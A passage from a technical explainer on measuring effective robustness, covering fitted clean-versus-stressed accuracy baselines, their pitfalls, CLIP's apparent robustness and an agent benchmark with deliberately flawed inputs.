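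The effects are small partly because of the choice of tests. In an appendix, the paper adds a test on paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet objects, where models trained on extra data reached an effective robustness of up to +29.1 points. Combining a technique that edits the training pictures in many ways with a similar one gave +11.2 points.

The term "effective robustness" has since acquired a second meaning. *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (Ponnock, 2026) uses it for a retention ratio, accuracy on shifted pictures divided by accuracy on ordinary ones. Ponnock trained image classifiers to copy a teacher model's attention maps, which record the parts of a picture that the model draws on. Across fifteen training runs, the ratio rose with the length of training, with a correlation of 0.978. Ponnock acknowledges that the same trend was negative when measured as a residual.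 The two measures can disagree like this when longer training also makes a model more accurate, because the ratio may rise with accuracy along the baseline itself, as it did on CIFAR-10.

When models have the same clean accuracy, the two definitions rank them in the same order, because both then increase only with the stressed score. Ponnock compared models at matched accuracy for this reason, and such comparisons need no fitted line.

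### Ten agents given flawed information

In *AgentPerturb*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) tested ten recent models as agents given flawed information. They altered one of four things: the user's request, the procedures for the task, the earlier conversation, or the descriptions of the available tools. Each alteration removed something necessary, added irrelevant material or introduced an error, giving 12 families of alterations in total.

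The language model DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose where a flaw could go in each task, and a language model wrote the altered text. A separate model then checked that the goal had not changed and that the task could still be completed. If a flaw removed a necessary fact, the agent could still succeed by asking a simulated user for it. The instructions limited errors to slips, such as misspellings and wrong names, that a careful agent could recover from. Awkwardly, DeepSeek-V4-Pro was also one of the ten models tested.

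In one task, the agent had to calculate the value an acquisition would add. The buyer trades at 17.1 times earnings and buys the target at 4.5 times earnings. The target earns $466 million, so the answer is (17.1 − 4.5) × 466, or about $5,872 million. The altered notes left out the 17.1 multiple, but it still appeared twice in a slide deck the agent could open. The agent multiplied 4.5 by 466 without rereading the deck or asking about the missing figure, and reported $2,097 million, which is the price of the target.

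The tasks came from two benchmarks, 25 from each. APEX-Agents simulates work in investment banking, management consulting and corporate law, and Toolathlon requires long sequences of steps across ordinary software. Each model attempted every task once in its clean form and once with a flaw from each family, for a total of 25 clean and 300 stressed runs per model on each benchmark. All the models used the same agent software.

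The resulting scores are not comparable with published ones. *APEX-Agents* (2026) describes a benchmark of 480 tasks and reports that the best model at the time solved 27.3% of the banking tasks on a single attempt. Xu and colleagues used 25 tasks, which they describe as the whole benchmark, and their grader gives partial credit. Their ten models score between 40% and 88%. On Toolathlon, they kept the 25 of 79 tasks for which all runs finished within their computing budget, which may have favoured shorter tasks.

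Every model scored lower on both benchmarks. The average score fell from 70.3% to 55.0% on APEX-Agents and from 25.0% to 18.4% on Toolathlon. Xu and colleagues conclude that performance degraded more on Toolathlon, where the relative drop was 26.4%, compared with 21.8% on APEX-Agents. But the drop was larger on APEX-Agents in both percentage points (15.3 against 6.6) and logits (0.66 against 0.39), so their conclusion depends on measuring the drop as a ratio.

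On APEX-Agents, flawed procedures and irrelevant additions did the most harm, but several other families of flaws were nearly as bad. On Toolathlon, removing information from the user's request did far more harm than any other family. These comparisons cover only the five models with results for every family on both benchmarks.

The researchers also asked whether different flaws hurt the same tasks, after removing the influence of clean performance and the particular model. Families that altered the same target had an average correlation of 0.45, compared with 0.37 for families that shared only a type of flaw. They infer that where a flaw occurs matters more than its type. But the uncertainty range for the 0.08 difference extends down to zero, and pairs of families that shared neither target nor type had a correlation of 0.39.

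Success rates don't capture all the effects of a flaw. When Tencent's Hunyuan-3 succeeded despite a flaw, it used on average 73% more tokens than when it succeeded without one. The median barely changed, so a few very long runs caused the increase. For the same model, a false description of a tool lowered the success rate by 21 points, while adding a fake tool or removing a real one lowered it by 4 or 5. A tool with a false description still runs and returns no error, so nothing alerts the agent. Each figure is based on about 20 altered tasks.

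To test whether robustness follows capability, Xu and colleagues compared each model's relative degradation with its score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines results from many tests into one number. More capable models tended to degrade less, but the correlation was weak and not statistically significant on either benchmark. Rank correlations calculated from their tables are about 0.30 for APEX-Agents and 0.36 for Toolathlon. With ten models, a rank correlation must reach about 0.65 to be significant at the usual 5% level, so the result doesn't rule out a moderate relationship.

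Models with similar index scores can differ widely in robustness. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Flash score 53 and 52 on the index, but on APEX-Agents V4-Pro lost 4.4% of its clean score and V4-Flash lost 46.6%. The two benchmarks' rankings of the models were also almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of about 0.05. Xu and colleagues advise measuring robustness in the environment where an agent will work instead of inferring it from general capability.

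### A baseline for the APEX-Agents scores

Xu and colleagues compared models by relative degradation and did not fit a line from clean to stressed scores. The fits below are new calculations from their published scores. A score with partial credit is an average mark, so its logit is not strictly the log-odds of success.

With all ten models in the fit, the line is

logit(stressed) = −0.426 + 0.694 × logit(clean),

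and it accounts for 48% of the variation in the stressed logits (*r*² = 0.48). Claude Opus 5 has a clean score of 81.0%, or 1.45 in logits. The line turns this into 0.58, which converts back to 64.1%. Its stressed score was 68.2%, so its residual is +4.1 points. The table gives the results for all ten models, in order of retention ratio, and the last column comes from a second fit that leaves out DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

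| Model | Clean | Stressed | Retention ratio | Residual, all ten in the fit | Residual, V4-Flash left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 40.0% | 39.0% | 0.98 | +6.0 | +11.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84.0% | 80.3% | 0.96 | +13.0 | +5.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 85.5% | 80.6% | 0.94 | +11.5 | +3.5 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 68.0% | 58.4% | 0.86 | +6.0 | +3.7 |
| Hunyuan-3 | 64.0% | 54.1% | 0.85 | +4.8 | +3.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 81.0% | 68.2% | 0.84 | +4.1 | −2.7 |
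| GLM-5.2 | 72.0% | 52.3% | 0.73 | −3.4 | −7.1 |
| GLM-5.1 | 56.0% | 33.3% | 0.59 | −10.3 | −8.6 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 64.0% | 36.4% | 0.57 | −12.9 | −13.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 88.0% | 47.0% | 0.53 | −25.2 | −33.7 |

Kimi-K3 has the highest retention ratio but only the eighth-highest stressed score. In the first fit, its residual is less than half that of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, partly because its maximum possible residual was smaller. The line predicts a stressed score of 33.0% for Kimi-K3, and its clean score is 40.0%, so its residual could not exceed about +7 unless stress improved its performance. The same limit for DeepSeek-V4-Pro was almost +17.

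The other part of the reason is DeepSeek-V4-Flash. It has the highest clean score of the ten and a stressed score of only 47.0%, so it sits far below the others at the right-hand end of the graph. A point in that position tilts the whole line, which lowers the predictions for strong models and raises them for weak ones. Without it the line becomes

logit(stressed) = −0.568 + 1.005 × logit(clean),

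and *r*² rises to 0.80. The slope is now almost exactly 1, so the new baseline is nearly a constant fall of 0.57 logits for every model.

The change reorders the models, even though their answers are the same. Kimi-K3 now leads with +11.6 points, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro drops from +13.0 to +5.3 and GPT-5.6 Sol from +11.5 to +3.5. Claude Opus 5 goes from better than expected to worse than expected. In a group of ten, a single reference model can determine whether another looks robust.

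Some of the results hold in both fits. Five models have positive residuals in both, and four have negative residuals in both. Hunyuan-3 and Qwen3.8-Max have the same clean score of 64.0%, so any line gives them the same prediction, and their residuals differ by 17.7 points in both columns.

There is also reason to be wary of the score that changes the slope of the fitted line. Xu and colleagues examined all 30 cases in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash succeeded on a clean task and failed on a flawed version. In 27 of them, the agent's reasoning never mentioned that anything might be wrong. Only 10 of the 30 came from APEX-Agents, where a 41-point drop over 300 stressed runs amounts to about 123 tasks' worth of credit. Partial credit could explain the difference only if most of the loss came from work that was still partly correct.

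### Leaving the judged model out

Including DeepSeek-V4-Flash in the fit also reduced its own shortfall, from 33.7 points to 25.2. A line fitted to the other nine models predicts a stressed score of 80.7% for it, but adding it to the fit lowers that prediction by 8.5 points, to 72.2%.

This happens to every model, because least squares pulls the line towards each point in the fit. A model's pull on its own prediction depends on the number of models and on how far its clean score is from the average. If DeepSeek-V4-Flash's stressed logit had been 1 higher, the ten-model line would have predicted a logit 0.31 higher for it. For Kimi-K3, which has by far the lowest clean score, the figure is 0.46, so its own baseline would rise by nearly half of any unusual robustness it has. With 78 reference models, the average figure is only about 0.03. Taori and colleagues also kept the models with robustness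 techniques out of the fit, so these models could not shift the baseline they were measured against.

A small study should therefore refit the line for each model using only the other models. Kimi-K3's residual is +10.7 points when the line is fitted to the other nine models, compared with +6.0 when Kimi-K3 is included in the fit. Refitting doesn't settle whether DeepSeek-V4-Flash belongs among the reference models. If it is also excluded, Kimi-K3's residual rises to +20.9, but the remaining eight models all have clean scores of 56% or more, so the calculation has to extend their line down to Kimi-K3's 40%. Claude Opus 5 has a residual of +4.8 against the other nine and −3.3 when DeepSeek-V4-Flash is also excluded. Each clean score is based on 25 single attempts, so differences of a few points would be uncertain even with an agreed reference group.

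The same table shows why a residual should appear beside an absolute comparison. If we loosely treat Kimi-K3 as an intervention on the earlier Kimi-K2.6, its relative robustness on APEX-Agents is 39.0 − 58.4 = −19.4 points, although its effective robustness is positive in every fit. Conversely, GLM-5.2 scores 19.0 points more than GLM-5.1 under stress but remains below the fitted line. A company choosing between the two GLM versions for this kind of work would reasonably take the newer one despite its negative residual.

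### The same calculation on Toolathlon

On Toolathlon the ten models lost between 11.6% and 55.6% of their clean scores, which suggests large differences in robustness. The fitted line suggests much smaller ones. It is

logit(stressed) = −0.02 + 1.39 × logit(clean),

with an *r*² of 0.95, and every residual lies between −2.7 and +2.6 points. The models with the lowest clean scores also lost the largest shares of them, so the line treats most of the variation in relative degradation as normal for the models' clean scores. Xu and colleagues divided by the clean score to stop weak models from looking robust because they have little to lose. On this benchmark the division makes weak models look fragile.

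A residual of a few points can still matter when scores are this low. GLM-5.2 scored 1.9 points below its prediction, but the prediction was only 9.0%, so its score was about a fifth lower than expected.

The residuals agree no better across the two benchmarks than the ratios did. DeepSeek-V4-Flash is the worst of the ten on APEX-Agents by a wide margin, but its residual on Toolathlon is +0.4. Kimi-K3 has the lowest residual on Toolathlon, at −2.7.

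## When clean and stressed accuracy follow a line

The fitted line accounted for 95% of the variation in the ten agents' stressed scores on Toolathlon, but only 48% on APEX-Agents. A residual is informative only if the reference models' scores fall close to the line.

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, studied when such lines appear. They trained more than 3,000 models on image tasks, tested them on ordinary and shifted data, and fitted lines on the probit scale, which is similar to the logit scale. Researchers now call the pattern "accuracy on the line".

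### The probit scale

The probit of an accuracy *p* is Φ⁻¹(*p*), where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. An accuracy of 50% has a probit of 0 because half the curve lies below its centre. An accuracy of 84% has a probit of about 1 because 84% of the curve lies below the point one standard deviation above its centre. The probit also stretches differences near 0% and 100%, but less than the logit does.

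| Accuracy | Probit | Logit | Logit ÷ probit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.25 | 0.41 | 1.60 |
| 80% | 0.84 | 1.39 | 1.65 |
| 90% | 1.28 | 2.20 | 1.71 |
| 99% | 2.33 | 4.60 | 1.98 |
| 99.9% | 3.09 | 6.91 | 2.24 |

If the ratio in the last column were constant, a straight line on one scale would also be straight on the other. The ratio changes little up to about 90%, so the choice between probits and logits rarely matters there. Suppose a baseline passes through two points: a clean score of 60% with a stressed score of 50%, and a clean score of 90% with a stressed score of 80%. For a clean score of 75%, a probit line predicts a stressed score of 63.5%, a logit line 63.1%, and a line through the raw percentages 65%. For a clean score of 99%, which is beyond both points, the predictions are 95.5%, 96.2% and 89%. Choosing probits over logits changes the residual by less than a point, but using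 raw percentages can change it by several points.

### Shifts with and without a line

Miller and colleagues found close fits for several very different shifts.

| Clean test | Stressed test | Models | *R*² on probit axes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, another rebuilt test set | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | STL-10, pictures from a different benchmark | 456 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-10 | The same pictures with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
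| ImageNet | The rebuilt ImageNet pictures | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Images from 2016–2018, scored on the worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Computer-drawn objects | The same kind of scene with altered light and texture | 39 | 0.975 |
| Wildlife photographs | New camera locations, models first trained on ImageNet | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife photographs | New camera locations, models trained from scratch | 63 | 0.536 |

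The lines held for many kinds of model. On CIFAR-10.2, modern neural networks lay on the same line as much older methods, such as nearest neighbours, which copies the labels of the most similar training pictures. Changing a model's settings, training it for longer or giving it as little as 1% of the training pictures moved it along the line but not away from it. On a test like this, a developer can't get a positive residual just by training for longer on the same data.

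For other shifts, clean and stressed accuracy did not follow a usable line. In Camelyon17, models detect tumours in images of breast tissue, and the stressed test uses images from a hospital that supplied none of the training data. Models with 95% clean accuracy scored anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 95% on the new hospital's images. Averaging each model's scores over ten training runs did not remove the scatter. Any baseline fitted to these scores would give large residuals even to ordinary models.

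Even a simple stressor can weaken the linear relationship between clean and stressed accuracy. When Miller and colleagues added independent random noise to each pixel of the CIFAR-10 images, *R*² was only 0.44. It rose to 0.93 when they used noise that varied across pixels in the same way as the images.

### A line from bell curves

To explain the lines, Miller and colleagues analysed a deliberately simple world with two classes. Each class is a round cloud of points in *d* dimensions, with its centre at μ or −μ and a spread of σ. A linear classifier θ separates the classes with a flat boundary. Its accuracy depends only on how many standard deviations separate a cloud's centre from the boundary, so

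probit(*c*) = θ·μ ÷ (‖θ‖σ).

The stressor multiplies the distance of the centres from the origin by α and the spread by γ. It also pushes the centres a distance β in a random direction Δ. Substituting the new values gives

probit(*s*) = (α ÷ γ) × probit(*c*) + (β ÷ γσ) × (θ·Δ ÷ ‖θ‖).

The first term is a straight line with slope α ÷ γ, the same for every classifier. The second is how far each classifier departs from that line. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is nearly at right angles to any given one, and their overlap is typically about 1 ÷ √*d*. With 100,000 dimensions the overlap is about 0.003, so every linear classifier falls almost exactly on the line. If α is 0.7 and γ is 1, a clean accuracy of 90% gives a stressed accuracy of 81.5%, and 98% gives 92.5%. In a simulation, some nonlinear classifiers followed the same line, although the proof doesn't cover them.

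The proof requires the direction of the push to be unrelated to the classifier. An attacker who knows the classifier can choose the most harmful direction, which raises the overlap from about 0.003 to 1. Suppose α and γ are both 1 and the push is one standard deviation long. The targeted classifier falls from 90% to 61%, while a classifier that relies on unrelated directions stays at 90%. Their residuals would differ by 29 points only because the attacker targeted one of them. Miller and colleagues note that real models with similar clean accuracy can also differ widely under attack, depending on their training.

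The line can also fail if the original data clouds spread further in some directions than in others while the added noise spreads equally in all of them. This led the team to try noise matched to the shape of the data on CIFAR-10, and the results fit a line better, which supports their explanation.

### A line from shared mistakes

Mania and Sra give another explanation, which does not require bell curves, in *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* (2020). They start from the observation that image classifiers tend to make the same mistakes. For every pair among 66 ImageNet models, the weaker model was right and the stronger one wrong on fewer than 9% of pictures. For about three-quarters of the pairs, the figure was below 5%. If two models with accuracies of 60% and 70% made their mistakes independently, it would be 18%.

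In the extreme case, a stronger model gets every picture right that a weaker one does. For example, three models might score 60%, 70% and 80% on the original test. All three get the same 60% of pictures right, the second and third both get another 10%, and only the third gets a further 10%. If the first group makes up 50% of the new test and the other two make up 12% each, the models score 50%, 62% and 74%. Plotted against the original scores, these fall on a straight line with a slope of 1.2.

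The models no longer fall on a line when the slices grow or shrink by different factors. If the first slice grew to 40% and the second disappeared, the models would score 50%, 90% and 90%. The middle model would be 20 percentage points above the line through the other two.

Accuracies therefore follow a line only if the models make similar mistakes and the shift is moderate. Mania and Sra measured how much the shares of such slices changed between the old and new ImageNet pictures. For a shift of that size, they proved that the middle of these three models can be at most 5.5 points off the line if the stronger models get right everything that the weaker ones do. They also constructed a case with independent mistakes where it is 16.3 points off.

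A large residual may also mean that the model makes different mistakes from the reference models, or that it responds to a part of the shift that affected none of them. An evaluator can check for different mistakes by counting the questions that the model gets right and stronger reference models get wrong.

A good probit fit doesn't show which explanation is correct. For the 66 ImageNet models, the probit line had an *R*² of 0.998, but two straight segments on ordinary axes reached 0.997. Mania and Sra suggest that the probit line may fit well by coincidence. A single straight line on ordinary axes reached 0.988, but its largest residual was 4.4 points, compared with 1.0 for the probit line. A residual of +2.1 points, like the one Taori and colleagues found for a model trained on 11,000 categories, would stand out from the probit line but not from the single line on ordinary axes.

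### Curved relations between groups

A model can learn a spurious correlation, a cue that goes with the right answer in the training data but not elsewhere. For example, if most cats in the training pictures are indoors and most dogs are outdoors, a model can score well by using the background. In *Accuracy on the Curve*, Liang, Mao and colleagues (2023) trained 500 models on each of six image datasets. In a typical set-up, 90% of the training pictures came from a majority group and 10% from a minority group, and the stressed test contained equal numbers of each.

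Plotting minority accuracy against majority accuracy gave a curve that bends upwards. On probit axes, the curve became straight for the three datasets without a spurious correlation but stayed curved for the three with one. In a controlled experiment with a fixed number of training images, strengthening the spurious correlation made the curve bend more. Over part of the range, models that did better on the majority consistently did worse on the minority.

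Fitting a straight baseline to this curve creates false differences in robustness. Suppose three models on the curve have clean scores of 70%, 80% and 90% and stressed scores of 50%, 54% and 66%. The best-fit straight line gives them residuals of +1.3, −2.7 and +1.3 points. The middle model looks fragile and the others look robust, although all three lie on the same curve.

Liang and colleagues also tested a method that uses how often pairs of models agree to estimate stressed accuracy without labels. Under a spurious correlation, the method overestimated accuracy because models that relied on the same cue made the same mistakes. Shared mistakes therefore don't guarantee that clean and stressed accuracy follow a straight line.

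### Falling lines

Higher clean accuracy sometimes goes with lower stressed accuracy. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) found this in the Camelyon17 tissue images, in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*. They took ten trained networks and retrained only the last layer of each, with ten random starting points and one to ten passes through the data. Within nearly every network, the versions with higher clean accuracy tended to score lower at the new hospital. They also found inverse relations, to varying degrees, on four of five other datasets.

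The choice of models can hide this pattern. When Teney and colleagues plotted all ten networks together and kept only the versions with ten passes, the points formed a nearly vertical band. A slope fitted to such a band is unreliable, so the baseline is little more than the average stressed score.

Suppose instead that stressed accuracy rises with clean accuracy across different kinds of model but falls as clean accuracy rises within each kind, and an evaluator fits one line to all the models. A developer could then earn a positive residual by stopping training early, which would lower clean accuracy and raise stressed accuracy. The gain under stress would be real, but the residual would not show how much clean accuracy the model had lost.

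Errors in the training labels can also reverse the slope of the line. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, trained more than 400 models on satellite images in which the region was a spurious cue for the label. With correct labels, clean and stressed accuracy rose together. When they corrupted labels with probability 0.5 and the models memorised all the corrupted labels, the relation became negative. Models that had not memorised them all still showed a positive but weaker relation.

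A model has to use irrelevant details to memorise wrong labels. Relying on them does little harm on ordinary data, but a shift in the data can change many of them at once. In Sanyal and colleagues' simulations with noisy labels, more training data raised clean accuracy but lowered stressed accuracy.

The slope of a baseline therefore depends on both the stressor and how developers trained the reference models. If those models memorised bad labels and the evaluated model did not, its residual may reflect that difference rather than any technique meant to make it robust.

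### What a close fit can hide

A close fit between clean and stressed accuracy can be a sign of a problem with the benchmark. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) derived the conditions under which a shift exposes a model's reliance on spurious cues. When these conditions hold, the line disappears. Most of the leading benchmarks they audited still had one, which suggests that those benchmarks are unsuitable for testing whether models rely on such cues.

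*Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), an article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, illustrates the problem with a model that detects collapsed lungs. Many of the X-rays of collapsed lungs also showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after making the diagnosis. A model that relies on the tube could miss patients who have not yet been treated. If tubes also appear with collapsed lungs in the stressed test, this model's accuracy could fall exactly on the line.

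Such a benchmark can still measure how a new camera or a foggy picture affects accuracy, but a residual near zero on it doesn't rule out dependence on a spurious cue. An evaluator worried about chest tubes needs a test in which the presence of a tube doesn't predict the diagnosis.

A test can also contain both patterns. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched widely used stressed tests for groups of examples on which better clean accuracy predicted worse stressed accuracy. Some of these groups made up more than half of the stressed test. Suppose model A has a clean accuracy of 90% and model B has 80%. On 60% of the stressed examples, A scores 65% and B scores 70%. On the other 40%, A scores 80% and B scores 50%. Overall, A leads by 71% to 62%, although it scores lower than B on the group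 that makes up most of the test.

### Language models and agents

Most of this evidence comes from image classifiers trained on the same dataset. Different developers train their language models on different data, so there is less reason to expect them to follow a common line.

The results for language are mixed. Miller and colleagues mention linear trends in language processing, but Teney and colleagues point to an inverse relation on three older benchmarks for judging whether one sentence follows from another. Stanford HAI reports that Salaudeen's audit also found spurious correlations in Civil Comments, a collection of online comments.

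For agents, Xu and colleagues' scores for ten models on two benchmarks are too few to establish a regularity.

### Checks before using a residual

The first check is to plot every reference model on the scale used for the fit. Colouring the points by model family and training stage can show whether stressed accuracy falls as clean accuracy rises within families, even though the line fitted to all the models rises.

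The evaluator should then test for curvature by adding a squared term or fitting the line in two pieces. The APEX-Agents scores show how fragile this test is with few models. On probit axes, a straight line through all ten models has an *r*² of 0.49, and a squared term adds almost nothing. Without DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the squared term curves the line upwards and raises *r*² from 0.79 to 0.89, an improvement close to the usual 5% threshold for significance. Kimi-K3's residual then falls from about +12 points to about +2, partly because Kimi-K3 itself pulls the curve towards its score. Ten models are too few to tell whether Kimi-K3 is unusually robust or the baseline is curved.

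Evaluators should also report the reference models' typical and largest residuals in percentage points, because *R*² can be high despite large residuals if the models cover a wide range of accuracy. In the original ten-model fit for APEX-Agents, the residuals have a standard deviation of about 13 points. Even DeepSeek-V4-Flash, at −25.2 points, is less than two standard deviations from the line.

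Finally, a baseline should not be used outside the range of its reference models' clean scores. For example, a line fitted only to the weaker models on ImageNet-A would not have fit the stronger ones. If a new model has a higher clean score than every reference model, it is safer to report its stressed score and its drop than a residual until there are comparable models to extend the baseline.

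## Choosing the reference models

Even a straight line that fits closely can give misleading residuals, because it shows only what is normal for the models it was fitted to. The best-known example is CLIP, an image model that OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP learned from 400 million captioned pictures from the web rather than from ImageNet's labelled photographs. To classify a picture, it compares the picture with short texts such as "a photo of a lemon" and picks the closest match. Researchers call this zero-shot classification, and it requires no ImageNet training.

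Most ImageNet classifiers lose about 12 points of accuracy on the rebuilt ImageNet test set, but CLIP loses only about 6. When ImageNet-trained models were the reference, CLIP was far above the line fitted to them on several natural shifts.

### What put CLIP above the line

*Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) considers five possible causes of CLIP's robustness: the number of training pictures, the kind of pictures, the captions, the texts used at test time, and the contrastive loss, a training objective that rewards a model for matching each picture with its own caption. Earlier experiments with smaller training sets had already ruled out the number of pictures.

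To test the effect of training on captions, the team recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet training images. They trained some models on these captions the way OpenAI trained CLIP, and others on the usual category labels. Both kinds followed roughly the same line, and neither came close to CLIP's robustness. Starting from OpenAI's trained text encoder raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

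They then did the reverse, keeping web pictures and removing most of the language. YFCC-15M is a set of 15 million captioned Flickr pictures. The team took a model trained on the pictures alone and trained it further on labels they made by searching the captions for category names. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and an average of 18.8% on the shifted tests, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for a CLIP model trained on the same collection. Its effective robustness was similar to CLIP's.

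Contrastive training on ImageNet pictures alone gave little or no effective robustness, and changing the texts at test time raised it only by lowering accuracy. That left the choice of training pictures as the main cause. CLIP's residual therefore reflects a difference between its training data and that of the reference models. This difference benefits a company that needs to classify sketches, but the residual would mislead a researcher who wants to know whether captions make models robust.

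### Predicting from two clean tests

Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, showed that changing the clean test can reverse which group of models looks more robust. They tested models trained on ImageNet and models trained on YFCC on the rebuilt ImageNet pictures. With ImageNet as the clean test, the YFCC models generally lay above the ImageNet models' line. With held-out YFCC pictures as the clean test, the ImageNet models mostly lay above the YFCC models' line. An unfamiliar clean test lowers a model's clean score, which lowers the stressed score that the line predicts for it and makes the model look more robust.

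Their remedy is to predict the stressed score from one clean test for each training set. If *x* and *y* are a model's accuracies on the two clean tests, the baseline function is

β(*x*, *y*) = expit(*w₁* × logit(*x*) + *w₂* × logit(*y*) + *b*),

where expit converts a logit back to an accuracy. Least squares finds the weights *w₁* and *w₂* and the constant *b*, so the baseline is now a flat plane through points in three dimensions.

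Suppose *w₁* and *w₂* are both 0.5 and *b* is −0.5. An ImageNet-trained model scores 70% on ImageNet and 60% on web pictures, and a web-trained model scores 60% and 70%. The plane predicts 53.2% under stress for both. If both score that, neither has any effective robustness. But if an evaluator uses only ImageNet as the clean test and fits a line with a slope of 1 through the ImageNet-trained model's scores, the line predicts 42.2% for the web-trained model, which then has a residual of +11.0 points. Using only web pictures as the clean test would give the ImageNet-trained model the same advantage.

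Shi and colleagues fitted planes to models trained on ImageNet, on a web collection (YFCC or LAION), and on mixtures of the two. The stress tests used the rebuilt pictures, renditions, sketches and object photographs.

| Models | Stressed test | Effective robustness, ImageNet only | Effective robustness, both clean tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 YFCC models | Average of four | +2.6 | +0.8 |
| 14 LAION models | Average of four | +6.0 | 0.0 |
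| Downloaded LAION models | Average of four | +22.6 | +1.3 |
| Downloaded LAION models | Renditions | +39.8 | +7.5 |
| Downloaded LAION models | Sketches | +38.9 | −1.3 |

The downloaded models, which are open copies of CLIP, are the best evidence because they were not used to fit the plane. Their average advantage nearly disappears, but they keep a 7.5-point advantage on renditions.

Shi and colleagues conclude that zero-shot CLIP models have no real advantage in effective robustness. *Interpreting CLIP* (Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2023) notes this result but keeps ImageNet as the only clean test, and finds zero-shot CLIP the most robust by both the retention ratio and the residual. The two groups disagree more about what to hold constant than about how the models behave. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) supports the view that data explains the gap. It attributes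 CLIP's strength on renditions largely to similar images in its training data, and a test on paintings is hardly a distribution shift for a model trained on many paintings.

The method can be used only if the evaluator knows what data every model was trained on and has a clean test for each source. It also assumes that the clean tests resemble each other more than they resemble the stressed test.

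### Effective robustness during fine-tuning

The residual can also change a lot within a single training run. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on data for a particular task. In *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned classifiers on ImageNet that had first been trained on JFT, Google's collection of 300 million pictures, and tested them after every pass through the data. Effective robustness on the rebuilt pictures rose and then vanished, although accuracy on both ImageNet and the rebuilt pictures kept rising. Some effective robustness remained at the end on renditions and object photographs. Models that started from random weights never had significant effective robustness.

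The line they fitted for ImageNet and the rebuilt pictures shows how this can happen:

logit(stressed) = 0.9225 × logit(clean) − 0.4896.

Suppose a model scores 70% clean and 61% under stress partway through fine-tuning. The line predicts 57.2% under stress, so the model's residual is +3.8 points. By the end of fine-tuning, the model scores 80% clean and 69% under stress. The line now predicts 68.8%, so the residual is +0.2 points. The model has gained 8 points under stress while losing nearly all its effective robustness.

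At the peak, the pre-trained models made different mistakes from the reference models. For 4.8% of the ImageNet test pictures, no reference model gave the right label, but the best pre-trained model got 237 of these right, about a tenth. This fits Mania and Sra's explanation that models fall on a line because they share mistakes.

Andreassen and colleagues could not preserve effective robustness through the end of fine-tuning. In one attempt, they fine-tuned an ImageNet model on CIFAR-10 while continuing to train it on ImageNet images. The model kept 63% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 39% without those images, but its effective robustness was no higher. A comparison between two fine-tuned models therefore depends partly on when each developer stopped training.

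### Gaming the residual

A developer can exploit this by choosing a version with a lower clean score, most crudely by adding random answers. Suppose a model on Andreassen and colleagues' line has a clean score of 80% and a stressed score of 68.8%. If the developer replaces half its answers with random guesses among the 1,000 categories, its scores fall to about 40% and 34.4%. The line predicts a stressed score of 29.7% for a clean score of 40%, so the altered model has a residual of +4.7 points.

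This has happened with real models, though not deliberately. Fang and colleagues tried over a hundred combinations of texts and category names with a trained CLIP model. Some combinations raised its effective robustness, but only by making it much less accurate. Mixing the model's answers with those of a random classifier had the same effect.

Comparing models with equal clean scores doesn't prevent this, because the ruined model would still beat an ordinary model that scores 40% clean. The plain drop also makes the ruined model look better, since it falls from 11.2 points to 5.6. The retention ratio stays at 0.86 because random answers shrink both scores by nearly the same factor, but other ways of lowering the clean score can still raise the ratio. Relative robustness reveals the damage, because the stressed score has fallen by 34.4 points.

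Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, looked for gains on both scores. They fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet and then averaged the weights of the original and fine-tuned models:

new weights = (1 − α) × zero-shot weights + α × fine-tuned weights.

| Version of CLIP | ImageNet | Average of five shifted tests |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 76.6% | 73.4% |
| Fine-tuned | 86.2% | 68.6% |
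| Averaged, with α = 0.5 | 86.8% | 76.9% |

Fine-tuning alone raised accuracy by 9.6 points on ImageNet but lowered it by 4.8 points on the shifted tests. The averaged model beat both of the other models on both measures, so we can call it an improvement without a fitted line. Averaging the weights of two networks usually produces an inaccurate model, but these two share a starting point, and the models between them stay accurate.

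The same study found that small changes in fine-tuning settings can greatly affect stressed scores. Two learning rates, which control how much each training step changes the weights, gave clean ImageNet scores within 0.3 points of each other but stressed scores up to 8 points apart. Gaming the clean score can't explain this difference.

The effective robustness of the averaged models still depends on the baseline. For those first trained on LAION, Shi and colleagues found an average of +8.3 points with ImageNet as the only clean test and +4.7 with both ImageNet and LAION. They drew no firm conclusion because it is unclear what counts as the training data of a model made by averaging two others.

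### Which shifts pre-training helps with

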